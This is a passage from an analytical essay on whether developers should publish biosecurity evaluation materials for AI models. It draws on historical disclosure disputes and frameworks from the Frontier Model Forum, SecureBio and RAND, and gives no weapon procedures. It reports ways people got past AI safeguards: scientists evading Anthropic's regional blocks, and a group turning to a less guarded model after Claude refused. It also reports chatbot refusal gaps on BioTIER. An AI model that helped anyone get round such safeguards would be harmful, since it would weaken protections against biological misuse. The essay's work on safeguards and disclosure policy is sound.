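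The missing names made the cases hard to interpret. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding.

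Publishing those facts would give an attacker little or no technical help, but it could ruin the reputation of a scientist who had only bypassed a regional block to use a better chatbot. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a few independent experts see the identities and the conversations, then publishing their conclusions. Weber and another outside specialist reviewed the report, but Volz does not say that they saw the evidence behind it.

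Anthropic was more open about other kinds of misuse. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report included snippets of malicious code and prompts.

According to Gounder, when Claude refused to help one of the groups, the group took its request to another AI model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it answered. Naming the model could send other people to it, but Anthropic could have said only whether it answered, which bears directly on how much Anthropic's safeguards achieve. If the model did answer, a published transcript of Claude giving the same help would have added little for that group.

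## What earlier publication disputes and known attackers show

Scientists and governments argued over publishing dangerous details long before AI biosecurity evaluations existed. Those disputes are the closest evidence we have of how well redaction works. The few groups known to have sought biological weapons also left some evidence of what they read and where they got stuck.

### The bird flu papers

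In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

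NSABB wanted the main finding published because it showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat. But the board feared that the details would let others make such a virus, so it recommended removing the data needed to repeat the work. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this recommendation unprecedented. In 2005, the board had reviewed papers on another influenza virus and supported open publication.

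*Science* and *Nature* would consider redacted versions only if flu researchers and health officials around the world could still get the full details. The US government began looking for a secure way to share them. Experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded in February 2012 that nobody could set one up quickly, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), and US and Dutch export rules were among the obstacles. No system was in place when the board met again at the end of March.

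At that meeting, the board reversed itself and unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the genetic changes could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding health information.

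The six dissenters judged Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. They also thought that focusing too much on laboratory changes might distract from more important ones in nature. In a leaked letter, one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal.

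Both papers eventually appeared in full, and no known attack has drawn on them in the 14 years since. WMDP has been public for less time, but even 14 years is too short to rule out a rare attack.

The board changed its mind within four months. Some of the reasons were new facts about the viruses, which are a proper basis for revising a decision. But the lack of a secure way to share the details also made redaction much less attractive, though this had no bearing on how dangerous the details were. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

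Redaction should be easier for AI tests than for the H5N1 flu data, because health agencies on several continents could use that data, while a biosecurity test's full rubric is useful mainly to a fairly small group of evaluators and reviewers. Some test designers already share restricted material with vetted users, as Ackerman and colleagues did with their ordered list of tasks. The H5N1 decision is therefore weak support for publishing a whole rubric. Much of the case for full publication rested on benefits that a rubric doesn't offer and on the difficulty of sharing restricted material with vetted users, which evaluators have partly overcome.

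The board later listed four attributes as possible grounds for restricting flu research, and two of them also apply to a test. One is that countermeasures are missing or inadequate. The other is that misuse would require little further information and only readily accessible skills and materials. This is more likely to be true of a rubric for a whole project than of VCT's separate fixes.

The board also joined the process late. Lewis and colleagues recount that Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011, and they warn that attackers can learn from a public dispute over whether to release something which approaches experts fear most. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding what to publish before they write the questions, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP.

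### A toxin that the old antitoxin could stop

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. They had found it after an infant developed botulism, and the available antitoxins did not work against it in their tests. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its requirement that authors deposit such data. David Relman, the microbiologist who later asked The New York Times to leave out details of a chatbot's answers, supported the decision. An editor of the journal said in WFDD's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* that the full details would come out once a new treatment existed.

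A new treatment turned out to be unnecessary. When scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finally obtained the microbe, they found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralised the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* reports that Susan Maslanka, the lead author of the CDC study, guessed that the first team got a different result because it had used an older antitoxin that may have been weaker.

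Government scientists released the sequence in December 2014, once they knew of the CDC's early results. The secrecy had lasted little more than a year after the first report, but other laboratories could have largely ruled out the feared danger sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy also reduced the number of groups able to work on a countermeasure, even though the sequence was withheld because no countermeasure existed.

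This is the clearest real example of secrecy hiding a mistake about how dangerous something is, a drawback the SecureBio employee acknowledged. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake with a rubric.

But redacting the paper caused only part of the delay. The CDC needed the microbe itself to test the antitoxin, and NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the scientist at the centre of the dispute ignored federal officials' requests for it for two years. Those officials had not recommended keeping the sequence secret. The department told NPR, in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), that it rarely identified agents of this kind and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

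Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, approved of leaving the sequence out of the paper but not of withholding it from everyone. CIDRAP reports that he thought the California team could have shared it with other laboratories under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. To stop researchers from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data or that the restriction could expire.

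A neutral holder and an expiry date would both suit AI evaluations. Developers compete, so a neutral holder would be more credible than a rival or the developer itself. An expiry date makes even more sense for a test than for a toxin, because a rubric adds less to what public models already provide as those models improve. A developer could promise to review a withheld rubric after a year and publish every point that public models can supply by then.

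### When every fact is already public

Neither dispute tests the aggregation argument, since both papers reported new results. The best-known test came in 1979, when the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and no access to classified documents. He pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. Government lawyers argued that even if the separate facts were public, combining them could cause serious harm.

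A federal judge blocked the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a set of instructions for building one. About six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* then published the article.

The case showed that an outsider could assemble public facts and that a court order could not keep them from spreading, and it is often cited as proof that secrecy about such facts is futile. But the lawsuit probably gave the information away faster, because by trying to suppress Morland's theory, the government revealed that much of it was right. A reader who came across the theory in an ordinary magazine would have had no way to know that. Someone reading a transcript can similarly learn from a grader's marks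 which answers are right.

The case also doesn't show whether the article made anyone more dangerous. Very few readers could have acted on it, because a hydrogen bomb design is useless to a country without a working fission bomb and a large industry.

The Nth Country Experiment tested more directly how far trained people can get with public facts. Beginning in 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from the open literature. After about three person-years of work, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

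Supporters of publication can fairly cite this as evidence that experts overestimate how much protection their secrecy provides. But three person-years is also roughly how much work a finished design would have saved someone else. That would be trivial for a state with thousands of engineers, and about seven months for a group of five people. The laboratory kept the physicists' design secret even though they had worked from public sources, much as Gopal and colleagues later kept their checklist private.

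The physicists also had help that ordinary readers lack. They could describe an experiment, and experienced designers would tell them what the result would have been. This feedback was more like a rubric or a good chatbot than a library. The physicists also only had to produce a design on paper. Much of a bomb's behaviour can be calculated in advance, whereas biologists often have to experiment, so a correct plan probably leaves a would-be bioweapon maker further from a working weapon than it leaves a bomb maker.

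### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several people who work on biological risks cited the cult in a Financial Times article, which The Irish Times carried as *Artificial intelligence*. They worry that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups.

Aum had tried biological weapons first, and as far as anyone knows, the weapons harmed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues later interviewed imprisoned members of the cult about its biological and chemical programmes. Aum had money, laboratories and university graduates. Someone with graduate training in biology led the biological work, and a chemist with a master's degree led much of the chemical work, using the published literature. The chemical programme got much further than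 the biological one. In 1993, members sprayed a bacterium over part of Tokyo, but it was a strain used in animal vaccines and could not cause the disease they wanted, and their spraying equipment worked badly.

A rubric might have prevented some of those failures. An expert marking Aum's plan might first have asked whether the group had the right organism, much as the beer rubric begins with checking the reading. A rubric would have helped less with the cult's other problems, which included a leader who made unrealistic demands and subordinates who had good reasons not to report bad news.

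Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons began with other people's warnings. In a 1999 memo, which a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, its second-in-command Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Lewis and colleagues also trace the programme to American concern about bioterrorism. They add that Japan took the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and that this helped to inspire Japan's own, earlier programme.

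These are the best historical examples of an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda was attracted by the general claim that the weapons were within reach, and neither the warnings nor the treaty contained a method. If AI evaluations create the same hazard, it comes mostly from the headline result that a model can help novices, which developers already publish and newspapers repeat. Withholding the rubric would barely reduce that hazard, though it would avoid showing an interested group which approach experts took most seriously.

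After the memo, al-Qaeda collected scientific papers and recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, and later a Malaysian with a degree in biology. It set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but the US-led invasion in 2001 ended the work before it produced a usable weapon. It is uncertain how close the group came. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had believed before the invasion.

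Both groups looked for people with scientific training rather than relying on an untrained person to follow a document. The people they found had some relevant knowledge but little or no experience of making weapons. Such people could probably follow a good rubric, and one would have been more useful to them than to a veteran of a state programme.

### Full instructions that still didn't work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of weapons programmes, argue that accounts of the threat give too much weight to information and materials and too little to how people acquire skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. In one Soviet case, a new plant received detailed written procedures from an established one, but getting the process running still took years of work and help from experienced staff. Vogel studied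 an American laboratory that assembled a virus from its published genetic sequence. She found that one preparation it relied on was hard to reproduce from the written method, and that people learned to make it by working alongside colleagues who already could.

Both scholars also stress how a programme is run. Scientists build up skill in stable teams that can discuss what went wrong, and secrecy makes this harder. Anthropic mentions that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme did not know its purpose and thought their work was basic or defensive. People who don't know what a project is for will find it harder to notice that a colleague has solved their problem. A small terrorist group that hides its work has the same difficulty and fewer colleagues to ask.

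This research is the best historical support for the argument that withholding evaluation materials is overcautious. The Soviet plant had trained staff and far better documents than any evaluator would publish, yet the documents were not enough. It is hard to see how a page of grading criteria would have gotten Aum past the same obstacle.

But a troubleshooting rubric, unlike an ordinary written procedure, contains some of the know-how that the experienced staff brought with them. The cases also date from before novices could watch laboratory techniques on video or send a photograph of a failed experiment to a chatbot. Beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues succeeded at growing cells, which suggests that some know-how that was tacit in the 1980s is now easier to acquire.

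The historical evidence is also limited. Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The two groups are not a random sample, because historians know about them through arrests, trials and captured computers. A state programme that succeeded might still be secret, and a group that gave up early would have left no record. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five Americans, to a scientist at an army laboratory. If that is right, the attacker had expertise that no published test could have improved much.

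### Who has been asking Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five biology cases that give a more recent picture of who might want such help. All five involved working scientists who reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. The table lists what they wanted, according to Anthropic.

| User | Subject | Help sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists using a platform that served dozens of researchers | Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Writing a grant application, which Claude's filters blocked; later, editing research documents |
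| A researcher with a credible institutional background | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning studies, analysing data, interpreting results and editing |
| A customer of a reseller with more than a dozen clients | How a family of viruses evades immunity | Drafting a complete grant application, in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Venom toxins, with new painkillers among the stated aims | Building a catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones |
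| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning several toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | Computer-based design and quarterly progress reports |

Most of this is desk work that scientists commonly give to chatbots. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. The researcher who drafted an application in an hour got more substantive help, because Claude supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

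The evidence that any of these people wanted a weapon is weak. Gregory Koblentz, the biodefence scholar, told Gounder that studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because all of them are existing public health threats, and that armies also fund research to protect their own troops. Another specialist said the cases could be legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to use the same tools as their American and European counterparts. But Susan Monarez, a former CDC director who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the findings supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

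Even if her reading is right, published evaluation materials would have been of little use to these five. They had their own projects, and seem to have had colleagues and laboratories too. They wanted a fast assistant for their particular questions, but a rubric contains answers to questions other people chose. A scientist looking for a new version of a toxin would learn little from a test on standard virology problems.

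However, these cases can't show that novices are uninterested. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and it reported subtler conversations rather than those in which people openly stated a harmful purpose. It thinks people who do so are often less sophisticated. Its search of 30 days of activity covered users linked to state institutions, so it was bound to find mostly trained people. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

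Other evidence, including the ChatGPT conversations that the Wall Street Journal investigated, suggests that less qualified people ask too. According to the Irish Times, University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used several chatbots to design explosive devices, among other purposes.

Trained scientists are still more likely than novices to read evaluation materials. A rubric in the appendix of a technical report is hard to find and hard to follow without some background. A novice who can get a chatbot to answer their questions has an easier source of help, though the chatbot's web search might find the rubric.

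Among trained people, the most experienced would gain least. The people Aum and al-Qaeda recruited are a better guide to who might gain something. They had degrees in roughly the right subject, but no mentor and nobody they could safely ask whether the plan was sound. Hong and colleagues tested people with less training than these recruits, and the scientists in Anthropic's cases appear to have had much more support.

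## How evaluators decide what is too hazardous to print: expert judgement and its critics

A company preparing a system card can't know whether its readers will include people like those Aum and al-Qaeda recruited, but it has a growing set of reporting rules, most from 2025 and 2026, in which specialists recommend what to print and what to withhold. Many of these specialists have seen tests that outsiders have not, so their rules are evidence about hazard. How much weight the rules deserve depends on what the specialists based them on and whether two specialists would apply them to the same item in the same way.

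### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum published its advice in March 2025. It sorts information about an evaluation by who should see it.

| Who should see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general field of biology, an outline of the methods, one example question, participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the main findings and limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
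| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |
| The few parties who need it to guard against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

The Forum does not list answer keys, rubrics or transcripts separately. A rubric would presumably count as a detailed method or as part of a private question set, and a transcript could reveal a model's weaknesses. Most of the disputed material therefore falls outside the public tier, although the Forum does not argue separately for excluding it.

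By default, information moves to a wider tier only when there is "high confidence" that this will not create information or attention hazards. This precautionary rule is stricter than weighing marginal hazard against benefit. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a rubric would add nothing to what attackers have, and thinks outside reviewers would probably find a serious flaw in it. Publishing the rubric might well do more good than harm, but it would stay private under the default, because 80% is not high confidence and the rule does not count the benefit of finding the flaw. The Forum does discuss the benefits of openness, and it calls its recommendations general rather than absolute.

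The Forum's brief draws on discussions with experts and reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms, which have a stake in the advice because it covers their own reports. The brief doesn't give the number of experts or how they divided, but its footnotes record some of the disagreement. Many experts wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to get the best performance out of a model during testing. Others disagreed, and the Forum put the techniques in the middle tier because there was no consensus for making them public. Under a rule like this, disagreement among experts keeps material from being made public even if most of them favour publishing it.

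Some evaluators have published more than the Forum advises. It recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private, but Hong and colleagues published their pass marks, analysis plan and code. Their laboratory tasks were harmless, and the tiers do not distinguish studies with harmless tasks from those with hazardous ones.

The Forum also suggests that a model's weaknesses could be disclosed more widely after the developer fixes them, or after a set period such as 12 months. It gives no such period for rubrics or question sets, though these also grow less hazardous as public models become able to provide the same information.

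### When a developer says its model can't help

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to be able to check the claim, because the developer may rely on it to release the model with few protections. If the claim is true, the model also gave little dangerous help during the evaluation.

The second reason applies well to transcripts but not to answer keys. Experts wrote the key, so it remains correct however badly the model did. If every chatbot failed a brewing test, the transcripts would be full of bad advice, but the key would be more valuable than usual because nobody could get its contents from a chatbot. A developer who says its model can't do the task could therefore publish many of the transcripts, without the graders' corrections, and still have a reason to withhold the key.

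The Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk for a model that has crossed a danger threshold. Readers then get the least detail about the most worrying models. But a finding of danger needs less checking than a finding of safety, because a company has little commercial reason to invent a result that obliges it to add restrictions.

### One example question

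The Frontier Model Forum wants reports to include one example question from each benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus redacted. In their August 2025 STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample answer. Developers may redact major parts of both, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. To earn full marks, developers must also state whether the example is typical of the test, which makes it harder to pick an unusually harmless question.

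McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they changed or dropped criteria that people flagged as potentially sensitive. They kept the request for an example, which is modest evidence that specialists do not consider a redacted example hazardous. The experts were a wider group than the Forum's members.

Two months later, three members of the STREAM team applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included an example question, even though OpenAI had published a redacted one in its 2024 study. The omission matters most for private tests. Readers of Anthropic's report, for example, could not tell whether its set of 33 questions about biological weapons tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. *What do model reports say about their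 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* offers two possible explanations, that developers may worry about helping attackers or about test questions ending up in training data, but a single redacted question carries little of either risk.

The same comparison found omissions that hazard cannot explain. Google DeepMind left out the expert virologists' scores on VCT, which the other two companies printed. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on VCT, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology, but it had used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format without explaining how it might affect the scores, although a sentence on this would have helped readers without helping an attacker. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended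 method at that time.

These findings come from three reports published in one season, and the researchers judged for themselves whether each report met each criterion. They also thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

### A rubric and a missing range

Ho and Berg complained that Anthropic had not published the rubric or score range for a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the rubric, because someone writing such a plan could use it to check their work.

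The trial's danger threshold was five times the internet-only score of 25%, or 125%. If scores could not go above 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. If scores could go higher, the threshold may have been sensible. If Anthropic had printed the maximum score, readers would know which was the case.

Ho and Berg also had to guess how Anthropic had calculated a second figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. They thought it might be the gain divided by the score with the model, which would fit a fivefold improvement:

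> (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8

A definition like this contains no biology.

Anthropic was otherwise the most open of the companies. It reported about ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. It also gave thresholds for particular tests, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Critics could find the problem with the fivefold threshold only because Anthropic had published that threshold. Ho and Berg agreed with the company's decision to apply stricter protections, but they worried more broadly that companies might prefer to find less risk, because finding risk leads to restrictions on their products.

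Developers could answer much of this criticism by giving a reason for each omission, which an independent expert could then check. For example, a developer might say that it withheld a rubric because the rubric describes a workable plan, or that it withheld questions to keep them out of training data, which is unrelated to attackers.

### Letting someone else look

McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer who leaves material out of a report because it is hazardous should show that material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The body then makes a statement about the material, and the developer prints the statement in the report. A developer who does this loses no marks for the omission.

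This would have worked well for Anthropic's trial. An institute could have read the rubric and confirmed, without revealing anything about the plans, that the threshold was achievable. But the developer still chooses what to omit, and the standard doesn't require the outside body to judge whether the omission was necessary. A reviewer who has already read the material could easily add that judgement.

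SecureBio, which tests models for several developers before release, also requires itself to indicate whether any redactions in its own reports materially affect its conclusions. Readers can then largely ignore a redaction that covers only the name of a virus, but should trust the conclusion less if the redaction covers the main evidence that a model is safe. Developers see the reports in advance and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor results.

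SecureBio also keeps material secret so that developers can't tune a model to particular questions. It withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests from them and reports only overall scores. Hazard alone doesn't easily explain this secrecy, since a developer's biosecurity team would be among the safest readers of an answer key.

### A hazard test made from chatbot prompts

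SecureBio decides what to redact as hazardous by checking whether the material falls within the refusal set of BioTIER, its benchmark of chatbot refusals, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or by doing both.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides the benchmark's 542 prompts into three groups. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts, whoever asks. It should answer another 149, which concern research that someone could misuse, only for verified scientists. It should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though many touch on risky subjects. The refusal set combines the first two groups because ordinary users should not get answers to either. It makes sense to apply the same limit to published reports, since anyone can read them. Evaluators could also use the second group to help decide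 what they may share with vetted researchers.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. This procedure is more explicit than the Forum's, but the resulting set may lack the hardest cases, because any prompt that still divided the reviewers was excluded. *BioTIER* describes the current boundary between dangerous and acceptable knowledge as a gradient rather than a solid line. An evaluator with a borderline rubric needs the most help with items on that gradient.

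The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats BioTIER as a test of refusals under "a specified policy for general users", which is different from a measure of marginal hazard. Such a policy can sensibly require a chatbot to refuse a question even when the answer is available elsewhere, as it often is here. One public model answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the refusal set, and only ten prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models tested. If SecureBio redacts a passage because it matches one of the other 388 prompts, an attacker may be able to get some version of it from a chatbot.

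The chatbot's version could be wrong, however. The researchers recorded whether a model supplied what the prompt asked for, but did not check whether the answer was accurate or usable. Four leading closed-weight models answered only about 60% of the refusal set between them. A correct, expert-checked passage could still add something to what the most permissive chatbot provides.

The test could also miss a real hazard. A virologist's unpublished fix for a failed experiment might be the most useful line in a rubric without resembling any of the 398 prompts. For material like this, the outside consultation matters more than the benchmark, but SecureBio's wording allows it to rely on either.

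The specialists also differ over whether to name models with weak protections. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing undue attention to them, though it accepts naming a model that is already public. SecureBio ranks public models by name and updates the results online to push developers to improve. But it concealed what one theme was about, because most of the models answered every prompt in it. It seems to think attackers gain more from knowing which subject the safeguards miss than which models have weak safeguards.

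### Scoring the risk

A numerical scale might make such judgements more consistent. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* gives a worked example in which a study scores 3 out of 5 for the probability of misuse and 2 out of 5 for its impact. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, where the advice is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. For an AI evaluation, that might mean publishing the model's scores and withholding the rubric.

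The probability scale comes from a standard for US intelligence analysts. RAND merged the standard's two lowest bands, so a score of 1 covers everything up to 20%. Almost any realistic estimate of the chance that a particular rubric will lead to a successful attack would fall in this band. If an attack would kill a million people, a 0.01% probability means 100 expected deaths and a 20% probability means 200,000, but both score 1.

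The RAND team acknowledges this weakness and recommends calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but grave events. That is good advice, but most biosecurity evaluations concern such events, so they would again need the kind of estimate that the grid was supposed to replace.

The team developed the framework by searching the literature, consulting colleagues, and trying out the questions on invented scenarios and real RAND projects. These steps can show that the form is practical, but not that studies with higher scores are more dangerous. Researchers also score their own projects, although managers review the answers and can call in an independent panel.

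In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) base release decisions on the amount of detail in a model's answer. Their scale has four levels: a refusal, general concepts, some technical detail, and a complete procedure. They plan to release most answers at the first two levels after routine screening, redact answers at the third where necessary, and keep complete procedures out of unrestricted release.

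Evaluators publish the rating scale, the instructions for raters, the analysis code and cleaned-up descriptions of the scenarios. Researchers who want the original high-risk prompts or the most detailed answers may have to explain their purpose, their affiliation and how they will protect the data. Even then, they may get only the part they need. Evaluators can publish the ratings even when they withhold the answers, so outsiders can check the statistics without reading anything dangerous.

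This rubric is safe to publish because it describes kinds of detail rather than correct answers. A brewing version would award a high level to an answer that "gives a temperature, a waiting time and the order of the steps", whereas the five-point rubric for the stalled beer includes the actual temperature, time and order. A developer that considers its task-specific rubric too hazardous to publish could still publish general scoring instructions like these.

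### Would two experts withhold the same things?

Two people independently rated 250 of the answers in BioDisclose and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement about how detailed an answer was, not about how dangerous it would be to print. A more detailed answer isn't necessarily more dangerous, since a complete procedure may already be in textbooks while a sentence of partial advice may be new. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports against their standard to see whether the scores matched, but this tested how people judge the quality of reporting, not hazard.

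In their published principles, neither the Frontier Model Forum nor SecureBio gives a comparable figure for hazard or cites a survey of experts on it, so readers can't tell how often specialists working separately would withhold the same items.

Percentage agreement could be misleading here. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 items as too hazardous to publish, but only five items are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 items, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. They also disagree about two-thirds of the 15 items that at least one of them would withhold. What gets published would then depend heavily on which reviewer the developer asked.

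The same rate of individual error can also lead to too much secrecy or too much openness, depending on who has to agree before an item is published. Suppose a committee of five publishes an item only if every member approves. If each member independently mistakes a harmless item for a hazardous one 10% of the time, the committee will withhold 41% of harmless items (1 − 0.9⁵). Now suppose five developers hold the same hazardous item and decide separately whether to publish it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, the chance that at least one publishes it is also 41%.

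Experts can disagree about a single document, as when the NSABB split 12 to 6 over one of the bird flu papers. Nobody knows whether that split was unusual, because boards seldom have to vote in public on a rubric.

Measuring agreement would take fairly little effort. Evaluators could give the same questions, answer keys, rubrics and transcripts to a dozen specialists under confidentiality agreements, ask each to mark what they would withhold and explain why, and publish the level of agreement but not the items. Even if agreement were high, the specialists could be wrong, because people with similar training can share a mistake. To test for that, the organisers could include facts that several public models readily supply and see how many specialists marked them as adding to the hazard.

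### Why some would still withhold everything

One reply to the critics is that nobody can reliably judge these materials item by item, because two redacted items that are safe separately may be unsafe together. One developer might publish the stalled-beer question without the temperatures, and another might publish a similar question with the temperatures but without the waiting time. A reader who found both could piece together the whole remedy. Developers could catch such overlaps only if they saw each other's unredacted material, which is an argument for using the Forum's trusted networks before publication.

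Small chances of error also add up over a long test. If a careful reviewer has a 1% chance of missing a hazardous detail in each of 100 items, the chance of missing at least one is 63%. This is a strong reason not to publish a whole set of sensitive questions and answers after a quick review, but a much weaker reason to withhold a single example, where the chance is still 1%.

Publication is also permanent, and restricted sharing may be harder to control than it appears. One expert the RAND team consulted pointed out that limiting the spread of information is very difficult once the government has it, even on a "need-to-know" basis. A leak from a small group would still usually reach fewer people than open publication, and reach them later.

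Delaying publication can lead to a permanent mistake, even though waiting often makes sense when publishing could cause one. McCaslin and colleagues argue that clear reporting is especially important before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If outside experts first see the rubric a year later and discover that it missed a dangerous ability, they are too late to change the decision. A confidential review before the release would let them find the flaw in time without making the rubric public. The developer could publish the range of scores, the answer format and the number of graders immediately, since none of these would help anyone carry out an attack.
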